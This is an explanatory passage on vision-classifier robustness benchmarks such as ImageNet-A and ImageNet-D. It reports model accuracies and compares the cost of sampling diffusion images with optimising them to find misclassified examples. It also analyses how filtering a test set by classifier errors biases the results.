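Typical classifiers are right at least 90% of the time on ordinary ImageNet photographs of the 200 classes in ImageNet-A. On ImageNet-A itself, a newly trained ResNet-50 scored 2.2%, a deeper ResNet-152 scored 6.1%, and the best model in the first results, the vision transformer DeiT-base, scored 28.2%. More training data of the usual kind helped only moderately. A ResNet-50 first trained on about 14 million labelled images reached 11.4%.

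Recent models do far better. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports 92.6% for its largest model, which learned by matching 5.4 billion web images with their accompanying text. The model classifies a picture by comparing it with the class names and needs no training on ImageNet's labels. *DINOv3* (2025) tested several large models differently, leaving each network unchanged and training only a final layer on ImageNet photographs.

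| Model | How it classifies | ImageNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Encoder, smallest | class names | 78.4% | 62.4% |
| Perception Encoder, largest | class names | 85.4% | 92.6% |
| Perception Encoder, largest | final layer trained on ImageNet | 89.3% | 89.0% |
| SigLIP 2, size g | class names | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| SigLIP 2, size g | final layer trained on ImageNet | 89.1% | 84.6% |
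| DINOv3 | final layer trained on ImageNet | 88.4% | 86.9% |
| Franca | final layer trained on ImageNet | 84.8% | 56.5% |

Some models score higher on ImageNet-A than on ImageNet because ImageNet tests all 1,000 classes, including the easily confused ones that ImageNet-A leaves out. Models with similar ImageNet scores can also differ widely on ImageNet-A. DINOv3 and Franca are less than four points apart on ImageNet but 30 points apart on ImageNet-A.

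Training the final layer on ImageNet raised the ImageNet accuracy of Perception Encoder and SigLIP 2 by about four points but lowered their ImageNet-A accuracy by four and six points, respectively. This fits the shortcut explanation, since a layer trained on ImageNet photographs can learn cues that hold only in those photographs. But the two papers' test procedures also differ in other ways, so the result is only weak evidence.

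Hendrycks and colleagues estimated their graduate students' accuracy on ImageNet-A at about 90%. The best models have reached that level, so researchers can learn little more about them from this set. The photographs came from public websites and may be among the billions of web images used to train these models, which could account for some of the gain. Newly generated images avoid this problem, at least until someone publishes them.

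### ImageNet-D: filtered diffusion images

Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to generated images in *ImageNet-D*. They paired each of 113 ImageNet classes with each of 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials, which gave 61,811 prompts, such as "A backpack in the wheat field", "A knitted backpack" and "A backpack made of leather". They then generated the images with Stable Diffusion 2.1.

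Most of the generated images were easy to classify. ViT-L/14, a large version of CLIP, gave the prompt label to 96% of the images with varied backgrounds and 94% of those with varied textures or materials, while its accuracy on ImageNet photographs was 75%. A random sample of the generated images would therefore have been an easy test.

Zhang and colleagues used four classifiers, which they call surrogate models, to find the hard images. Three were versions of CLIP and the fourth was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They kept an image only if all four misclassified it. They had tried one to eight surrogates, measuring the accuracy of three other models on the remaining images. Accuracy fell with each added surrogate, but more slowly after the fourth.

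Graduate students checked the images first, and then ten crowd workers judged each image they received. The workers answered whether they could recognise the named object and whether the object shown could be used as one. Each task of up to 20 images contained four controls: one image that clearly showed the class, one that clearly did not, and two repeated images to test consistency. Zhang and colleagues discarded the answers of anyone who failed a control and report 91% agreement among the remaining workers on a sample of the set.

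Both questions name the class, which may have encouraged people to find it. The second also lets through some odd objects, since a thing can serve as a bowl without looking much like one. If a classifier labels such an object as something else, it has not clearly made a mistake.

ImageNet-D has 4,835 images, of which 3,764 vary the background, 498 the texture and 573 the material. These are some of the results:

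| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-D | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 67.7% | 12.6% | 55.0 |
| ViT-B/16, trained on ImageNet | 72.1% | 12.0% | 60.1 |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 68.0% | 21.9% | 46.1 |
| LLaVa | 79.3% | 49.7% | 29.7 |
| LLaVa-1.5 | 89.1% | 72.0% | 17.1 |
| LLaVa-NeXT, 34B | 85.8% | 64.8% | 21.1 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.8% | 72.0% | 16.8 |

The last four are vision-language models, and their figures can't be compared with those of the first three because Zhang and colleagues asked them to name the main object from only two options, the correct class and the wrong class that CLIP ViT-L/14 had rated highest. Random guessing would score 50%, so LLaVa did no better than chance. In their question template, the correct class comes first, which would help any model that tends to choose the first option.

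All the models in the table date from early 2024 or before. Current vision-language models would probably score higher, given how much accuracy on ImageNet-A has risen, but the old figures are not enough to estimate how much higher.

A further experiment suggests why the ImageNet classifiers did so badly. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 for ten more epochs (passes through the training data) on ImageNet alone, on ImageNet plus extra photographs, or on ImageNet plus an equal number of generated images that the surrogates had classified correctly.

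| Extra training images | ImageNet-D | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6% | 21.5% |
| Photographs | 10.4% | 24.8% |
| Easy generated images | 27.9% | 26.1% |

ObjectNet consists of photographs of household objects in unusual positions and places. The easy generated images raised accuracy by 19 points on ImageNet-D but by less than five on ObjectNet, where extra photographs helped almost as much. Much of what the network learned therefore seems specific to this generator's images. If so, part of what makes ImageNet-D hard for ImageNet classifiers is the look of Stable Diffusion's pictures, not their unusual settings.

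### The cost of sampling and of optimising

A researcher who wants natural adversarial examples can sample images until the classifier gets one wrong, or optimise an image until the classifier gets it wrong. Lin and colleagues report that a run of SD-NAE takes about a minute and that 43.5% of their runs succeeded. One success takes about 60 / 0.435 = 138 seconds of computing time on average.

Let μ again be the share of draws that give a natural adversarial example, and suppose that generating and classifying one image takes t seconds. Plain sampling then needs t/μ seconds per example. It is cheaper than SD-NAE when

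μ > t / 138

If generating an image takes one second (t = 1), the break-even share is about 0.7%. One second is an assumption, but it is plausible for Lin and colleagues' small images. Their run completes 20 optimisation steps in a minute, or one every three seconds. Each step generates an image and then calculates a gradient. Calculating the gradient typically takes about twice as long as generating the image, so generating the image should take about one second.

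A researcher could also end each run at the first misclassified image. Successful runs took 9.66 steps on average, or about 29 seconds, so the average time per success would fall to about 107 seconds and the break-even share would rise to 0.9%. Lin and colleagues point out that generators with only one to four sampling steps would make SD-NAE much faster. These generators would also speed up plain sampling, so the comparison should change little.

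The measured rates are mostly well above 0.7%. In the filtered benchmark of Dünkel and colleagues, between 8% and 9% of the unaltered images showed their intended class but were misclassified by a ResNet-50. At 8%, sampling takes 12.5 seconds per example, about an eleventh of the time SD-NAE takes. For classes that the classifier nearly always gets right, μ could fall below 0.7%, and optimisation would then be faster.

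ImageNet-D includes only images that four classifiers all got wrong, which are rarer. CLIP ViT-L/14 alone misclassified only about 4.5% of the pool, so the final set is at most that share. Zhang and colleagues do not give the pool's size, but the share would be below 0.7% only if they had generated at least about 670,000 images, or 11 for every prompt.

#### Human labelling

This comparison leaves out the work of the people who confirm the true labels. With plain sampling, they need to check only the images where the classifier disagrees with the prompt, but some of those are the generator's failures. If failures are a share f of all draws, people inspect 1 + f/μ images for each natural adversarial example they find. The table uses f = 7%, as in the invented batch of 1,000 images from earlier sections.

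| Share μ | Computing time per example | Images inspected per example |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 9 seconds | 1.6 |
| 5% | 20 seconds | 2.4 |
| 1% | 100 seconds | 8 |
| 0.7% | 143 seconds | 11 |

SD-NAE needs 2.3 runs per success. If people check the seed image of each run and the final image of the successful run, they inspect about 3.3 images per success. With f = 7%, sampling needs fewer inspections only when μ is above 3%. When human time is the limit rather than computing time, the break-even share in this example is about four times as high.

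Human time can easily exceed computing time. If ten workers each spend five seconds on an image, the total is 50 seconds, as much as the computing time for four sampled examples at μ = 8%.

Sampling also tends to find the same mistakes repeatedly. When Hendrycks and colleagues kept at most 15 photographs of each confusion, they discarded five-sixths of the remaining dragonfly photographs. If the same proportion of generated errors were redundant, sampling at μ = 8% would take about 77 seconds per useful example, still less than SD-NAE takes. But SD-NAE may also produce redundant errors, and nobody has measured how varied its errors are.

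#### Choosing the wrong class

SD-NAE can target a chosen wrong class, whereas sampling returns whatever errors the classifier makes. Sampling may quickly produce broccoli that the classifier labels "cauliflower", because the two look alike, but it may never produce broccoli labelled "forklift". If an 8% error rate were spread evenly over the other 999 classes, each would turn up once in about 12,500 draws, which takes three and a half hours at a second per draw. Real errors are concentrated in a few classes, so most of the others would take longer.

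This is an advantage of optimisation, but its size is unknown because the 43.5% covers any wrong label, and Lin and colleagues do not give a success rate for a specific wrong label.

### The bias of filtering by a classifier's errors

CLIP ViT-L/14 labelled about 95% of Zhang and colleagues' unfiltered images correctly. It labels none of ImageNet-D correctly, because the selection rule removed every image it got right. Its 0% score is therefore a badly misleading measure of how well it recognises generated objects, and any comparison with another classifier on this set would be biased against CLIP.

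The unfairness can produce a ranking where there is no difference. Suppose classifiers A and B each misclassify 10% of the images in a pool, and both are wrong on 4%. On a test set made of A's errors, A scores zero and B scores

1 − P(both wrong) / P(A wrong) = 1 − 0.04 / 0.10 = 60%

On a test set made of B's errors, the two scores are reversed, though neither classifier is better than the other.

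The usual response is to select images that several models misclassify and to test only models that were not used in the filtering. Both test sets meet the second condition. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a new ResNet-50 for their evaluation, and Zhang and colleagues report results for models other than their four surrogates.

These precautions deal well with the peculiarities of a single trained network. In both ImageNet-A and ImageNet-D, the filtering seems to be biased only against the particular networks used for it. If the ImageNet-A filter had been biased against ResNet-50s in general, the new ResNet-50 should have done worse than other networks of similar ability, but it scored 2.2%, level with DenseNet-121 (2.2%) and VGG19 (2.1%). On ImageNet-D, a ResNet-50 other than the surrogate scored 10.2%, between a ResNet-34 (9.7%) and a ResNet-101 (12.6%).

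The low scores also show that different classifiers fail on the same pictures. Collins and colleagues expect this because they think classifiers independently learn the same misleading cues. Shared errors are therefore good evidence that a weakness exists and is common.

Low accuracy on misclassified images is poor evidence of how serious the weakness is, however many models do the filtering. As a control, Zhang and colleagues selected ordinary ImageNet photographs that the surrogate models misclassified. CLIP ViT-B/16 scored 11% on these photographs and 22% on the selected diffusion images in ImageNet-D. LLaVa scored 41% and 50%, and MiniGPT-4 scored 65% and 72%. All three models did worse on the photographs, so a large drop in accuracy does not require generated images. Wrong labels in ImageNet may account for some of the difference, since selecting photographs that models get wrong also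 picks out mislabelled ones.

Keeping only the images that several classifiers appear to misclassify can increase the share of wrong labels. When a prompt for broccoli produces a cauliflower, every good classifier disagrees with the prompt, so the image passes each filter. A correctly labeled image that one classifier gets wrong passes the next filter only if that classifier gets it wrong too. In the invented batch, one classifier's disagreements consisted of 110 natural adversarial examples and 70 generator failures. If each further classifier repeats half of the remaining mistakes but rejects the prompt label on all 70 failures, four classifiers leave about 14 natural adversarial examples and the same 70 failures. The share of failures rises from 39% to 84%.

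The human check then has to remove most of the set, so its errors matter more. The test with one to eight surrogates also becomes harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues describe that test before the human check, so part of the fall in accuracy may come from a growing share of images that do not show their class.

Models that were not used in the filter may still be related to those that were. LLaVa encodes images with a CLIP ViT-L/14, the same kind of network as one of the surrogates, and the wrong option in each question was the one this CLIP scored higher. On the images with varied materials, LLaVa answered only 36% of the questions correctly. This is worse than guessing, which would be surprising for an independent model but not for one that inherited CLIP's errors. LLaVa-1.5 also uses a CLIP network from the surrogate group, yet it scored 72%, so sharing an image network with a surrogate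 does not by itself guarantee a low score. A stricter test would leave whole families of models out of the filter and compare the results.

Later models benefit from the same bias. ImageNet-A contains photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, so networks of its generation were bound to do badly on them, while newer models with different training were not. The rise in accuracy from 2% to over 90% is real progress on these photographs, but it greatly exaggerates progress on ordinary ones, which the older networks already classified correctly about 90% of the time.

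Publishing each model's accuracy on the unfiltered pool would correct much of this. For ImageNet-D, Zhang and colleagues give that figure only for CLIP ViT-L/14. Without the same figure for ResNet-101 and the vision transformers, readers can't tell whether their 12% reflects a few hard images that most classifiers get wrong or a general difficulty with Stable Diffusion images.
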